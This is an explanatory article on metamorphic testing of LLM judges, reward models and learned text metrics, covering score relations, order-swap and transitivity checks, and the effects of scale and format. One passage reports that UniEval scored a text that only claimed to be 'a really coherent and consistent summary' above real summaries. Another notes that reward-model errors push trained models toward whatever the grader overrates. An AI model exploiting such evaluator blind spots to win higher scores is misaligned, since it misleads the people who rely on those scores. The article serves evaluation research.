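# Metamorphic testing of LLM judges and reward models

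## Learned evaluators and the problem of missing correct answers

Metamorphic testing is a software engineering method for checking a program when nobody knows what its correct output should be. The tester runs the program on an original input and on a copy changed in a known way, then checks whether the two outputs are related as expected. Since about 2021, researchers have used the method on models that grade text. These models score essays, summaries, translations and chatbot replies, and developers of large language models (LLMs) rely on the scores to compare systems and train them. The method suits essay graders well because no answer key exists for an essay's score. The results are harder to interpret than in ordinary software, however, because an unexpected difference between the two scores may mean that the grader is at fault or that the tester expected the wrong thing.

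### Judges, reward models and text metrics

An evaluator is a learned model that scores or compares outputs, and its criterion is the quality it should measure, such as helpfulness or faithfulness to a source. The most familiar kind of evaluator is the LLM judge, a general-purpose language model that receives a grading prompt, usually with a rubric, and returns a verdict. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) described three forms in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. In single-answer grading, the judge reads a question and one answer and returns a score, for example from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it reads a question and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In reference-guided grading, the prompt also contains a worked solution.

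Pairwise comparison scales poorly because the number of pairs grows quadratically with the number of systems. Single grades scale better, but they can miss small differences and may shift when the judge model changes. A reference answer helps most where a wrong answer in the prompt would otherwise mislead the judge. GPT-4 sometimes accepted wrong answers to maths problems that it could solve on its own. With the default prompt, it did so in 14 of 20 trials on ten maths questions. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 solve each problem separately and put that solution into the grading prompt, the count fell to 3 of 20.

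Developers build a reward model differently. They collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask people which response they prefer, and train a network to output one number per response. The standard training objective comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, published in 1952. (The operators of Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous chatbots, apply the same model to turn votes into a ranking, according to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024).) Write r(x, y) for the number that the network gives response y to prompt x. The model puts the probability that a person prefers response a to response b at

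P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

For a pair in which people preferred y⁺ and rejected y⁻, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

and training minimises its average over all pairs. If the two responses score the same, the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If the preferred one is ahead by 2 points, it is about 0.13; if it is behind by 2, about 2.13.

Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula. Adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves every probability unchanged, so the training data don't set a zero point, and a reward of 3.2 is neither good nor bad in itself. A gap of 1, however, corresponds to a predicted 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring response. Because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, the added constant could differ between prompts without changing the loss, so the objective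 doesn't make scores comparable across prompts.

Judge scores are mostly used in evaluations, where they replace human ratings. In MT-Bench, an early example with 80 two-turn questions, GPT-4 grades each of the 160 turns out of 10, and the average is the system's score. Reward models pick the best of several candidate responses and supply the signal for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which turned GPT-3 into the instruction-following InstructGPT. Errors matter more in training, where they push the next model towards whatever the reward model overrates, than in a benchmark, where they misinform readers.

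Learned text metrics, such as BERTScore and BLEURT, are an older kind of evaluator. They usually compare an output with a human-written reference using the internal representations of a pretrained language model. Much of the early testing described below examined these metrics, before LLM judges were common.

### Why nobody can mark the score

Software testers call the mechanism that decides whether an output is correct a test oracle. For a program that adds two numbers, arithmetic is the oracle. The oracle problem arises when no such mechanism exists, or when using it would be impractical.

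The lack of correct answers is especially severe for learned evaluators. If a judge gives an essay 7 out of 10, nobody can mark that score right or wrong, because no fact about the essay makes 7 correct and 6 incorrect. A careful second reader might give it a 6, and a rubric rarely narrows the choice to one score. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) survey 93 studies in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*. They trace the difficulty to open-ended tasks with many acceptable outputs and to requirements such as "helpful" or "unbiased", which testers can hardly turn into exact assertions. Hiring more people to label data only partly solves the problem. Terragni (2026) notes in *From Untestable to Testable* that failures can be so sparse that confidence often requires tests on millions of inputs, and that labellers may disagree about what is correct.

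### Agreement with people, and what the average leaves out

In practice, developers check an evaluator against human opinion. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) sorts the benchmarks into two types. Pairwise benchmarks test whether the judge scores the preferred response above the dispreferred one, and single-rating benchmarks measure how well the judge's scores correlate with existing ratings. In some cases the preferences or ratings come from GPT-4, so a high result shows agreement with another LLM judge.

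The best-known agreement figure comes from Zheng and colleagues, who defined agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen judges, one from each type being compared, give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. On MT-Bench, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures are 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random verdicts.

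Leaving out ties cuts the comparisons between GPT-4 and the experts from 1,343 to 859. It also removes every case in which GPT-4 reversed its verdict after the two answers swapped places, because the study counted those as ties, so this inconsistency doesn't affect the 85% agreement figure. That figure is also an average over easy and hard comparisons. Agreement ranged from about 70% for pairs of chatbots with similar win rates to nearly 100% for pairs with very different ones. The 70% is more relevant when a judge has to choose between two close versions of one model.

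An agreement rate also doesn't show what the disagreements have in common, and for testing this is the important loss. If the right choice depends on a single wrong number in 5% of a benchmark's pairs, a judge that ignores numbers has to guess on those pairs and loses 2.5 points of agreement. That is less than the gap between 85% and 81%, and nobody looking at the total would notice it. The total also can't explain why a judge agrees with the human raters. Two chatbots' answers usually differ in length, tone, layout and accuracy all at once, so the judge may prefer the same answer as the raters for very different reasons. To find out what affects a score, a tester has to change one thing and keep the rest fixed.

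### Metamorphic testing

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed the method for ordinary programs in *Metamorphic Testing*. They started from test cases that a program had passed, which testers usually set aside as uninformative. They suggested assuming that the program still contained a bug and using the passed test to build the next one.

The standard example of metamorphic testing today is the sine function. Few people know the sine of 1.2 to many decimal places, but everyone who has taken trigonometry can check that sin(π − x) = sin x. The tester runs the program on 1.2 and again on π − 1.2, about 1.9416. If the results differ by more than rounding error, at least one of them is wrong, though the tester still doesn't know which one or what the right value is. Equal results don't show that the program is correct, because a program that returned −sin x, or zero for every input, would also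 pass this test.

The 1998 report gives examples from other kinds of programs. In an undirected graph, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x, which provides an easy check on large graphs where confirming the answer directly is impractical. A stronger example uses a linear equation solver with a planted bug. Given three equations, the program returns the correct solution, (0, 0, 1/3). Swapping the second and third equations cannot change the solution, but the program then reports that none exists. Substituting the original answer back into the equations would have confirmed it and missed the bug.

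For text evaluators, a score relation (a metamorphic relation in the software literature) is a statement of how the two scores should compare. A test case whose scores break it is a violation. In the 1998 sine example, a violation can only mean a faulty program because the identity is a theorem, but a score relation rests on someone's view of how an edit changes a text's meaning or quality. That view can be mistaken, so a violation may be a false alarm. Terragni's group ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three language models and checked 937 violations by hand. About 62% were real failures, and the rest were false alarms. Those tests were of models doing language tasks, not of judges, so the rate may not carry over to judges.

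### The route to text evaluators

The method entered language processing in a recognisable form with CheckList, a testing framework that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) presented in *Beyond Accuracy*. It has three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known labels, much like a unit test. "The food is not poor" should not come out as negative.
- An invariance test makes an edit that should leave the prediction alone, such as replacing one city with another in a complaint to an airline.
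- A directional expectation test makes an edit with a known effect. Adding "You are lame." to the complaint should not make its sentiment more positive.

Ribeiro and colleagues took two types of test from metamorphic testing, invariance and directional, neither of which needs labelled data. The late-2019 version of Google's commercial sentiment model failed 34.6% of the tests that added a negative phrase, meaning that its sentiment score rose by more than 0.1. It also changed its prediction in 20.8% of the tests that swapped locations. A research model based on RoBERTa, with 94.8% accuracy on its own benchmark, failed 13.2% of the negative-phrase tests.

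Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, applied the same idea to the graders. They wrote 34 templates for edits, each aimed at one criterion, and applied them to 25 metrics over six tasks such as translation and summarisation. They separated the criteria because people's ratings of text for fluency, coverage, relevance and so on often correlate only weakly, so a single overall score cannot reflect them all.

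The study also asked how far a score should fall. Fifteen annotators rated how badly each kind of edit damages a text. With p as the original output, p̂ as the edited one, h as the human score and f as the metric's score (both scaled from 0 to 1), the deviation is

s = (h(p̂) − h(p)) − (f(p̂) − f(p)).

If people would take off 0.8 for a negated sentence and the metric takes off 0.1, then s = −0.7, and the metric penalizes the edit too little. If people would take nothing off for writing "2 hours" as "two hours" and the metric takes off 0.3, then s = +0.3, and the metric penalizes the edit too much. The human penalty is an average for each kind of edit, so it doesn't reflect that a changed name can ruin one sentence and barely matter in another. This averaging does not easily explain the results, however. BERTScore, BLEURT and MoverScore were among the metrics that correlated best with human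 ratings, but in translation all three penalized added negations, antonyms, changed names and changed numbers far less than people would.

In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked for failures that follow from how a metric works. They added synthetic errors to human-written text and checked whether the scores fell to match. Formally, a metric failed a test if the damaged set did not score worse than the clean one.

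Their most striking results are for MAUVE, which scores a collection of texts against human-written ones. The default version used features from GPT-2. Ten random tokens at the end of each passage lowered the score from 0.961 to 0.005, but the same damage at the beginning lowered it only to 0.949. The cause was fairly clear, since MAUVE used the model's representation of the final token and GPT-2 attends mostly to nearby text. With features from RoBERTa, damage at the beginning lowered the score from 0.969 to 0.037. The GPT-2 version still passes the formal rule, because 0.949 is lower than 0.961, so the fault shows up only when someone checks how far the score fell.

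Other metrics scored nonsense higher than real text. One common metric is the perplexity of a text under GPT-2, which measures how badly the model predicts the text, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. Real Wikipedia passages scored −25.640, while random strings assembled from the ten most frequent four-word sequences scored −4.456. UniEval, which evaluates a summary by asking a language model yes-or-no questions about it, gave real summaries 0.864 overall. It gave 0.905 to a text that contained no summary, only the claim that "this is a really coherent and consistent summary" and a relevant one.

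These metrics are old and the numbers are of historical interest, but the finding that such tests and human agreement measure different things has lasted. BLEU, a word-overlap metric from 2002, passed every translation test that He and colleagues ran, although the learned metrics track human ratings better. The outcome also depended on the texts. Several metrics failed to penalise truncated summaries, but all of them penalised truncation in a set of mostly one-sentence news translations, where the clean output and the reference were nearly identical.

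### Blind spots and the opposite fault

A blind spot is a kind of quality difference that an evaluator repeatedly fails to reflect in its scores. The misses must share a description, such as "changed numbers" or "damage near the beginning", because any evaluator makes occasional mistakes. The difference must also be relevant to the criterion being scored, so a fluency metric whose score doesn't change when a name is wrong does not have a blind spot.

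The opposite fault is a score that changes after an irrelevant edit. Evaluators need to be tested for both faults, because a judge that gave every essay a 7 would never react to an irrelevant edit but would also miss every change in quality. For this reason, Sai and colleagues included templates that change the wording but not the quality, and they found BLEURT less stable than BERTScore when numerals were replaced with words. Zheng and colleagues found a cruder failure in judges from 2023. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and put the rephrased copy in front of the original list. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each rated the padded answer above the original in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. All three correctly declared a tie when the two answers were identical.

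## Relations between scores that a test can check

To test whether a judge overlooks wrong numbers, or whether bullet points sway it, a tester has it score an original text and an edited copy. The two tests require the scores to satisfy different inequalities. Some inequalities in common use are so lenient that an evaluator can satisfy them without reading the text.

### The general form

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, use the standard software definition. For a program f and two or more inputs x₁, …, xₙ, a metamorphic relation is an implication:

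R_in(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)).

R_in is the input relation and R_out is the output relation. For an evaluator, f(x) is the score, and x is everything the evaluator receives, such as the question, the answer and any source document. One metamorphic relation is that if x₂ is x₁ with one figure replaced by a false one, then x₂ scores lower than x₁. A violation is a case where the input relation holds but the output relation doesn't.

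A metamorphic relation is an implication, so a case in which the input relation fails is not evidence for or against the judge. Suppose a script that should insert a false figure instead changes "12,000" to "twelve thousand". The judge's score correctly stays the same, so counting this as a violation would be a false alarm.

Cho and colleagues keep the prompt fixed and edit only the text. Tests of judges can edit the grading instructions too. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for auditing judges that can also reword the judge's prompt or reorder the criteria in its rubric, neither of which should affect the score.

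### Invariance and the two directional forms

Write s₁ for the score of the original and s₂ for the score of the edited input. An invariance relation is

|s₂ − s₁| ≤ ε,

where ε is the tolerance. For an edit that should lower the score, the directional relation comes in two forms:

- strict: s₂ < s₁ − m
- weak: s₂ ≤ s₁ + ε

Here m is a margin of zero or more. For an edit that should raise the score, the two forms become s₂ > s₁ + m and s₂ ≥ s₁ − ε.

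The strict form requires the score to fall, while the weak form only rules out a noticeable rise, so any pair of scores that satisfies the strict form also satisfies the weak one. A new score between s₁ − m and s₁ + ε passes the weak test but fails the strict one. An evaluator with a blind spot produces such scores because it doesn't detect the damage and returns about the same number as before. Weak tests can therefore find evaluators that reward damage, but not blind spots.

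Weak relations are still common, and in ordinary software they are often the right choice. *MR-Scout*, a 2023 paper on extracting relations from existing software tests, gives the example that plain text should be no wider than the same text in bold. A strict inequality would wrongly fail a font whose bold letters take up the same space. The negative-phrase test of Ribeiro and colleagues also uses a weak relation. It counted cases where the insult had no effect as passes, so the failure rate of Google's model includes only cases where the insult made a complaint look clearly more positive.

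The strict form finds more faults, but the tester has to know more to use it. It's valid only if the edit does enough harm to move the score by more than m, whereas the weak form is valid as long as the edit doesn't help. No tolerance avoids this trade-off. *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs* (2026) proves for numerical programs that a tighter tolerance catches more faulty programs but also flags more correct ones. For a judge whose scores vary from run to run, testers can at least estimate the ε they need from repeated runs.

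The margin m and the tolerance ε also need to be compatible. In a demonstration by Hassell and colleagues on a 1-to-10 scale, a one-point change still counts as invariant, but any decrease counts as a detected degradation. An average score that falls from 8 to 7.5 would then pass both kinds of test. Setting m equal to ε prevents this, because a decrease then has to exceed the tolerance to count as a degradation.

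### One answer and five edits

Suppose a judge grades the faithfulness of a summary to a news item on a scale from 1 to 10. The item reports that a museum opened on 4 May 2019 and drew 12,000 visitors in its first month. The summary reads: "The museum opened in May 2019 and drew 12,000 visitors in its first month." The judge gives it 8. With ε and m set to 1, a score passes an invariance test if it is from 7 to 9, a strict test if it is 6 or lower, and a weak test if it is 9 or lower. The scores below are invented. An invariance test has only one form, so its result appears in both of the last two columns.

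| Edit to the summary | Expected score | Original | Edited | Strict form | Weak form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "drew" becomes "attracted" | same | 8 | 8 | pass | pass |
| The sentence becomes a bullet point | same | 8 | 6 | fail | fail |
| "12,000" becomes "2,000" | lower | 8 | 8 | fail | pass |
| Add "Entry is free", which the item doesn't mention | lower | 8 | 10 | fail | fail |
| "opened" becomes "closed" | lower | 8 | 3 | pass | pass |

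The choice of inequality matters in the third row, where the judge missed a wrong figure and only the strict form detects the judge's mistake. In the fourth row, the judge rewarded made-up content, and both forms detect the mistake.

If the judge had given the third summary a 7, it would still fail the strict test with m = 1 but pass with m = 0. The right value of m depends on how much one wrong figure should lower the score, which the inequality doesn't determine. The human penalties that Sai and colleagues collected for each kind of edit are one possible basis for m.

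### The scorer that always returns 7

A program that prints 7 for every input passes both invariance tests in the table. It also passes the three directional tests in their weak form, for a total of five out of five, compared with three for the judge. In their strict form it fails all three, which leaves it with two out of five.

The strict form is an improvement, but the judge and the constant scorer both pass two of the five tests under it, so a single pass rate doesn't distinguish them. The tester has to separate the two kinds of relation to see the difference. The judge passes one of the two invariance tests and one of the three directional tests, while the constant scorer passes both invariance tests and no directional tests.

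*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) generalizes this argument by describing a judge with two rates, one for how reliably its verdicts stay the same under irrelevant changes and one for how reliably they respond to relevant changes. A judge can have any pair of values between 0 and 1, so a perfect record on invariance tests puts no limit on how unresponsive it may be. Any equally weighted average of the two rates gives the same result for a constant scorer (1 and 0) and a scorer that reacts to every edit (0 and 1).

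An overall pass rate is an average of this kind, with weights that depend on how many tests of each type the suite has. The built-in catalogue of Hassell and colleagues has 15 invariance edits and 7 directional ones that apply to a judge scoring single answers. A constant scorer tested once on each edit would pass all the invariance tests and fail all the directional ones, for a pass rate of 68%. The tool avoids this problem by reporting the two rates separately. On MT-Bench items, the small open model Gemma 3 4B changed its verdict after irrelevant edits least often of the three judges in the study (2.4–2.8%, depending on which model wrote the edits), but it also lowered its score after the fewest damaging edits (47.4–53.0%).

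The responsiveness figure also needs to be read alongside the invariance figure. A scorer that picked every score at random from the whole numbers 1 to 10 would lower its score after 45% of damaging edits, not far below Gemma's rate, but it would fail 72% of invariance tests with a tolerance of one point. For this reason, *A Judge Should Know What Changed* treats a judge below a preset invariance floor as uninterpretable, however sensitive it looks.

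### A weak relation in use

Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, present a system in which a language model writes tests for a given judge. One of its tests is for a toxicity scorer, where a higher score means more toxic text. The original is a neutral description of a neighbourhood energy assessment. The edited version adds a sentence that likens a local association to a daycare room and recommends writing to it in very large print, with pictures. The relation is

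s_aug ≥ s_base − ε,

where s_aug is the score of the text with the insult, s_base the score of the neutral text, and ε an allowance for random variation.

The test's stated target is the ability to recognise implicit toxicity without profanity. A filter that only looks for swear words lacks this ability but would still pass, because it would give both texts the same low score. If the scale starts at 0 and the neutral text scores no more than ε, the test is impossible to fail, because the right-hand side of the relation is zero or negative and every possible score satisfies it. The strict version, s_aug > s_base + m, would test for the stated ability.

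A panel of three automated checks unanimously approved this test, and the approval was correct because adding an insult shouldn't make a text less toxic. Such checks weed out false relations, but a test based on a true relation can still be too weak to find anything.

### Ranking relations

*Datamorphic Testing* (2019), a paper on testing AI applications, defines relations over any number of results. A ranking relation uses four. Take two responses a and b to a prompt x, make the same edit to both, and write x′, a′ and b′ for the edited versions. (The edit may leave the prompt alone.) The relation is

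[r(x, a) > r(x, b)] = [r(x′, a′) > r(x′, b′)],

where each bracket equals 1 if the inequality inside it is true and 0 if not.

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a reward model still scores the better of two responses higher after both are edited in the same way. It compares rankings rather than raw scores because few edits leave quality exactly unchanged. For example, wrapping a response in quotation marks keeps its meaning but arguably worsens its style, so a lower reward could be justified. If both responses are wrapped, both get worse by the same amount, and the better one should still score higher.

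Another reason is that the training objective for reward models doesn't make rewards comparable across prompts. Suppose a model gives two responses 3.2 and 1.2, then gives them 1.0 and −1.0 after someone rephrases the prompt. An invariance test with a tolerance of 1 would report two violations, although the predicted preference is identical and the ranking relation holds.

This test passes when one response's lead over the other shrinks from 2 points to 0.1 but fails when the lead goes from 0.05 to −0.05, even though the second change is far smaller. It also passes when a model ranks the two responses wrongly both times, or when it gives every response the same score, which makes both differences 0.

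### Order swap and transitivity

For a judge that compares two answers, write y(A, B) = 1 if it prefers A when A comes first in the prompt, −1 if it prefers B, and 0 for a tie. Swapping the order shouldn't change which answer wins, so

y(A, B) = −y(B, A).

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that on 1,120 answer pairs, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite broke this relation in 25.3% of cases, Qwen3-4B in 44.4% and Llama3-8B in 76.2%. All three are small models. A judge that ignored the order and chose A, a tie or B at random, with probabilities p, q and r, would give the same verdict in both orders with probability p² + q² + r², which is at least one third. Random variation alone can therefore produce violations in at most two thirds of cases, so Llama3-8B's rate of 76.2% means that the position of the answers affects its verdict.

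*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses a finer version that compares the probabilities the judge assigns to the same candidate winning under each order. A drop from 0.95 to 0.55 removes most of the judge's confidence without changing the verdict, while a move from 0.51 to 0.49 hardly matters even though it flips the verdict.

Transitivity concerns three or more answers. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) splits its violations into two types. In the first, the judge prefers A to B and B to C, but does not prefer A to C. In the second, it calls A and B equal and B and C equal, but not A and C. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, 15.22% of the answer sets contained a violation of either type, and most inconsistencies involved ties.

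The second type is weak evidence of a fault, because a judge can produce it without making a mistake. Suppose a judge measures quality perfectly but declares a tie whenever two answers are less than half a point apart. Given answers worth 7.0, 7.4 and 7.8, it would call the first two equal and the last two equal, but prefer the third to the first. This is a violation only because the relation requires "equal" to mean exactly equal. The standard procedure, used by Wang and colleagues and many others, adds more ties by comparing each pair in both orders and recording conflicting verdicts as a tie. Some violations of transitivity may therefore result from order-swap violations.

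Feng and colleagues measure how inconsistent a set of verdicts is by counting the fewest that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking, with ties allowed. Each question has six answers, which make 15 pairs and, with each pair judged in both orders, 30 verdicts. Ties in the ranking must be transitive, so this measure would also penalize the half-point judge.

How much such inconsistency matters depends on how the judge is used. The comparisons that contribute most to inconsistency rates are often close ones, and *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that these matter least for recovering a ranking that people would give. But Feng and colleagues point out that a judge used for training has to tell apart subtly different outputs of a single model, so close pairs are mainly what it has to judge.

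A judge that returns a tie for every pair satisfies both the order-swap relation and transitivity, and is the pairwise counterpart of the scorer that always returns 7.

### Graded series

A tester can also make one text worse in steps, for example by adding one wrong figure, then two, then three. With s₀ as the score of the original, the weak relation is

s₀ ≥ s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ s₃,

with a tolerance at each step if the scores are noisy. A constant scorer passes it, so the tester should also require a minimum total fall, s₀ − s₃ > m. This is often easier to defend than a strict fall at every step, because the tester only has to be sure that three wrong figures matter. The pattern is informative too. Scores of 8, 8, 8 and 3 show a judge that reacts only to the third error, which a single edit would have missed or misdescribed.

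The steps have to be large enough for people to tell apart. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), a study of how severe language models' errors are, uses a nine-level scale from 0 to 4 in half-point steps. In a pilot study, the human rater reliably distinguished only six levels and used the half-point levels less often than the whole ones. The LLM judges used the half-point levels even less often. A test series with nine steps would require finer distinctions than the rater reliably made.

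### Six requirements as sources of relations

Testers also need a way to decide which relations to write. Ludwick and Hsiao start from six general requirements that apply to any scorer, and use the language model to interpret each one for a particular criterion. The paper names the six requirements but gives no formulas, so the relations in this table are one reasonable reading of them. In the second row, "cost" means the fall in score that a fault causes.

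| Requirement | A matching relation | Does a scorer that always returns 7 pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | More damage never raises the score by more than ε | yes |
| Subadditivity | Two faults together cost no more than the sum of their separate costs | yes |
| Repeatability | The same input scores the same twice, within ε | yes |
| Robustness | An irrelevant edit leaves the score unchanged, within ε | yes |
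| Dynamic range | The best and worst answers in a varied set differ by at least D | no |
| Calibration | An answer written to deserve level L scores L, within ε | only for levels near 7 |

Monotonicity gives directional relations and graded series, and its strict form would turn the first "yes" into a "no". Robustness gives invariance relations.

Subadditivity is the least familiar of these relations. If a wrong date lowers a summary's score by 2 points and a wrong name lowers it by 3, both errors together should lower it by at most 5. Checking this requires scores for the original summary, a version with each error alone, and a version with both. The relation doesn't always hold. If a notice states its deadline twice, deleting either mention does no harm, but deleting both removes the deadline, so the combined drop in score should exceed the sum of the separate drops.

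Repeatability is the special case in which the edited input is identical to the original. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a set of ready-made tests for judges, checks it by duplicating items and comparing the scores. Ludwick and Hsiao leave repeatability out of their main analysis because testing it requires no text written for a particular scorer. Repeatability alone is weak evidence that a judge is good. *LLM-as-Judge for Semantic Judging of Powerline Segmentation in UAV Inspection* (2026), which studies an image judge, treats it as a first requirement and separately tests whether the judge responds to degraded images.

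Testing a judge's dynamic range and calibration requires answers of known and varied quality. *Judge Reliability Harness* generates answers aimed at each level of a rubric and has a second language model confirm the level. If an answer misses its target, the harness retries with more random generation. The target level then serves as the correct score, so the check is closer to a comparison with labelled examples than to a metamorphic relation, and any mistakes the second model makes in confirming levels also affect the check. If that model is as lenient as the judge, the judge will appear well calibrated.

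### What the output format allows

A correct evaluator can break a strict relation when a score is already at the end of its scale. If an answer already has the lowest score, no edit can lower it. Ordinary software has the same problem at boundaries. *Bug or not Bug?* (2023) lists a relation for an arithmetic program in which multiplying the inputs by a constant above 1 should increase the output. If the inputs are zero, the output stays at zero, so a correct program fails the test. To avoid this problem, Hassell and colleagues apply damaging edits only to answers above the bottom of the scale or, where the judge returns pass or fail, only to answers that passed.

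An improvement can't raise a score of 10 out of 10, and damage may not lower it if the judge would have given the original a 12 on a longer scale. This matters because judges tend to score generously. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* reports that, on a scale from 1 to 10, Qwen2.5 70B and the specialised judge Selene-1 gave average scores between 7 and 8 even to the responses that had lost a preference comparison.

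Coarse scales distort small differences. Suppose an edit makes an answer 0.3 points worse and the judge rounds to whole numbers. A fall from 4.4 to 4.1 leaves the rounded score at 4, while a fall from 4.6 to 4.3 lowers it from 5 to 4. Whether the judge passes a test that requires a strictly lower score therefore depends on the answer's unrounded score before the edit.

The same paper shows how many comparisons this affects. It used pairs of responses with a known GPT-4 preference rather than edited copies, but the inequalities are the same. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B scored the preferred response strictly higher in 50.1% of pairs and at least as high in 92.6%, so 42.5% were ties. On a ten-point scale, the figures were 61.2% and 88.3%. The finer scale removed many ties, mostly in favor of the preferred response, but the share of pairs scored in the wrong order also rose, from 7.4% to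 11.7%.

A judge asked to score on a finer scale may still use only a few of its values. *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (2025) reports that systems allowed to give ratings from 0 to 100 often returned only 0 and 100. The probabilities that the judge model assigns to each possible score provide more detail. If it puts 60% on 4 and 40% on 5, the weighted average is 4.4. If an edit shifts this to 80% and 20%, the average falls to 4.2, although the most likely score is still 4. A strict test on the averages can detect this change, but it needs a margin larger than a hundredth of a point, because almost any edit will move an average by that much.

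Format also matters when a tester compares a judge's scores with its pairwise verdicts. Wang and colleagues require the answer with the higher score to win the direct comparison and answers with equal scores to tie. Llama-3.1-70B broke this relation in 23.32% of pairs on a five-point scale. Some of these conflicts are expected because, with only five levels, different answers must sometimes share a score, and any preference between them then counts as a contradiction. With weighted averages on a finer scale, the rate fell to 14.89%.

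Pairwise verdicts show the least about changes in an answer's score. If answer A deserves a 9 and answer B a 5, damage that brings A down to 7 should not change the verdict. Hassell and colleagues exclude directional tests for pairwise judges because a tester can't expect a reversal without first knowing how the damaged answer compares with the other one. The tester can still check the weak relation that damaging A must never turn a loss or a tie into a win for A. For a strict test, the tester can pair the original with its damaged copy and require the judge to prefer the original in both orders.

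## When the expected direction is wrong for open-ended tasks

Every directional test relies on the assumption that the edit makes the answer worse on the criterion, all else equal, which the scores alone can't confirm. That assumption is safe when the edit adds a false visitor count to a news summary. But LLM judges also grade advice, explanations and fiction, where the same edit can harm one answer and improve another.

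Most of the examples below use the same question, how to remove limescale from a kettle, and the same answer: "Fill the kettle halfway with equal parts white vinegar and water, bring it to the boil, leave it for an hour, then rinse it twice."

### The criterion sets the direction

Suppose a tester adds the sentence "The acid in the vinegar dissolves the calcium carbonate." A concision score should fall and a coverage score may rise, while a factual accuracy score should not change, because the sentence is true. Ludwick and Hsiao use this contrast between concision and coverage to argue that a general-purpose test for wordiness can't have a single expected relation. Formatting has the same problem, since splitting the kettle answer into bullet points matters for its professionalism but not for its faithfulness.

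They also checked whether seven general-purpose tests from Judge Reliability Harness suited scorers for faithfulness, fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity. Of the 35 pairings, 25 were suitable. Tests that a language model wrote for each scorer did better, at 108 of 133, but nearly one in five was still unsuitable. A majority vote of three GPT-5.2 predictions decided suitability, so the accuracy of these shares depends on how well that model interpreted each criterion.

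Even "correctness" can mean either agreeing with a reference answer or answering the question correctly. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, build graded series that start from a correct answer and add factual errors at four levels. One of their questions is who the United States won its independence from. The original answer describes Independence Day and mentions that the colonies were no longer under British rule. Level one moves the Declaration of Independence to 5 August, level two changes the year to 1781, and level three turns the federal holiday into an unofficial event. Only level four changes "British" to "Spanish". The study compares answers with the reference, and by that measure each level is worse than the one before. But a judge that only has to decide whether the answer names the right country could correctly give the original and the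 first three levels the same score.

### One edit, several changes

Deleting "then rinse it twice" from an answer removes a useful step and shortens the answer. If the score falls, the cause may be the missing step or a bias toward longer answers. If it rises, the cause may be a bias toward shorter answers, with the omission undetected. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) presents FBI, a benchmark of deliberately damaged answers. It has 69 cases of this type, each with a critical fact removed. A tester can partly separate the effect of missing content from that of length by also deleting a redundant phrase of the same length and comparing the changes in score.

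Tests for length bias usually rewrite a response in more words without adding information, but *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) warns that the rewrite may also change fluency or style. Comparing naturally long and short responses avoids the rewrite, but those responses may differ in quality.

The effect of adding a bullet can depend on the text it is added to. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a test in which the judge has to pick the more faithful of two versions of a factual answer, identical except that one starts with a bullet. The bullet doesn't change the content, so neither version is more faithful. How often judges chose the bulleted version depended on the length of the text after the bullet, so the result can't be read as a general preference for bullets.

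A graded series can also get worse on one quality while improving on another. In the Independence Day example, the original says that Congress voted for independence "two days earlier, on July 2". Level one moves the Declaration to 5 August but keeps this sentence, so the answer contradicts itself. Level three changes the date of the vote to 2 August, which adds another false date but removes the contradiction. A coherence judge could reasonably score level three above level one.

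### Qualities with a best amount

Length, hedging and politeness all have a best amount, which lies somewhere between none and as much as possible. Take length, and suppose the quality of an answer with L words is

q(L) = −(L − L*)²,

where L* is the ideal length. Adding k words improves the answer when L + k/2 < L*, that is, when the midpoint between the old and new lengths is still below the ideal. With an ideal of 100 words, 40 extra words improve a 60-word answer, make no difference to an 80-word answer, and harm a 100-word answer. A tester who expects padding to lower the score therefore needs to know where the original stands relative to the ideal, which is seldom written down.

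Judges' instructions conflict on whether a longer answer should score higher. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, found that GPT-4, Claude-1 and human raters all favored longer answers. The grading prompt listed level of detail among the qualities to assess, so part of this preference came from following the instructions. One set of rules in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) forbids the judge to penalize an answer for being short or to favor one for showing more work. Another set says that outputs should contain neither more nor less than the instruction asks for, which implies that adding content improves an answer only up to a point. The same padded answer could fairly score higher, the same or lower under these three sets of instructions.

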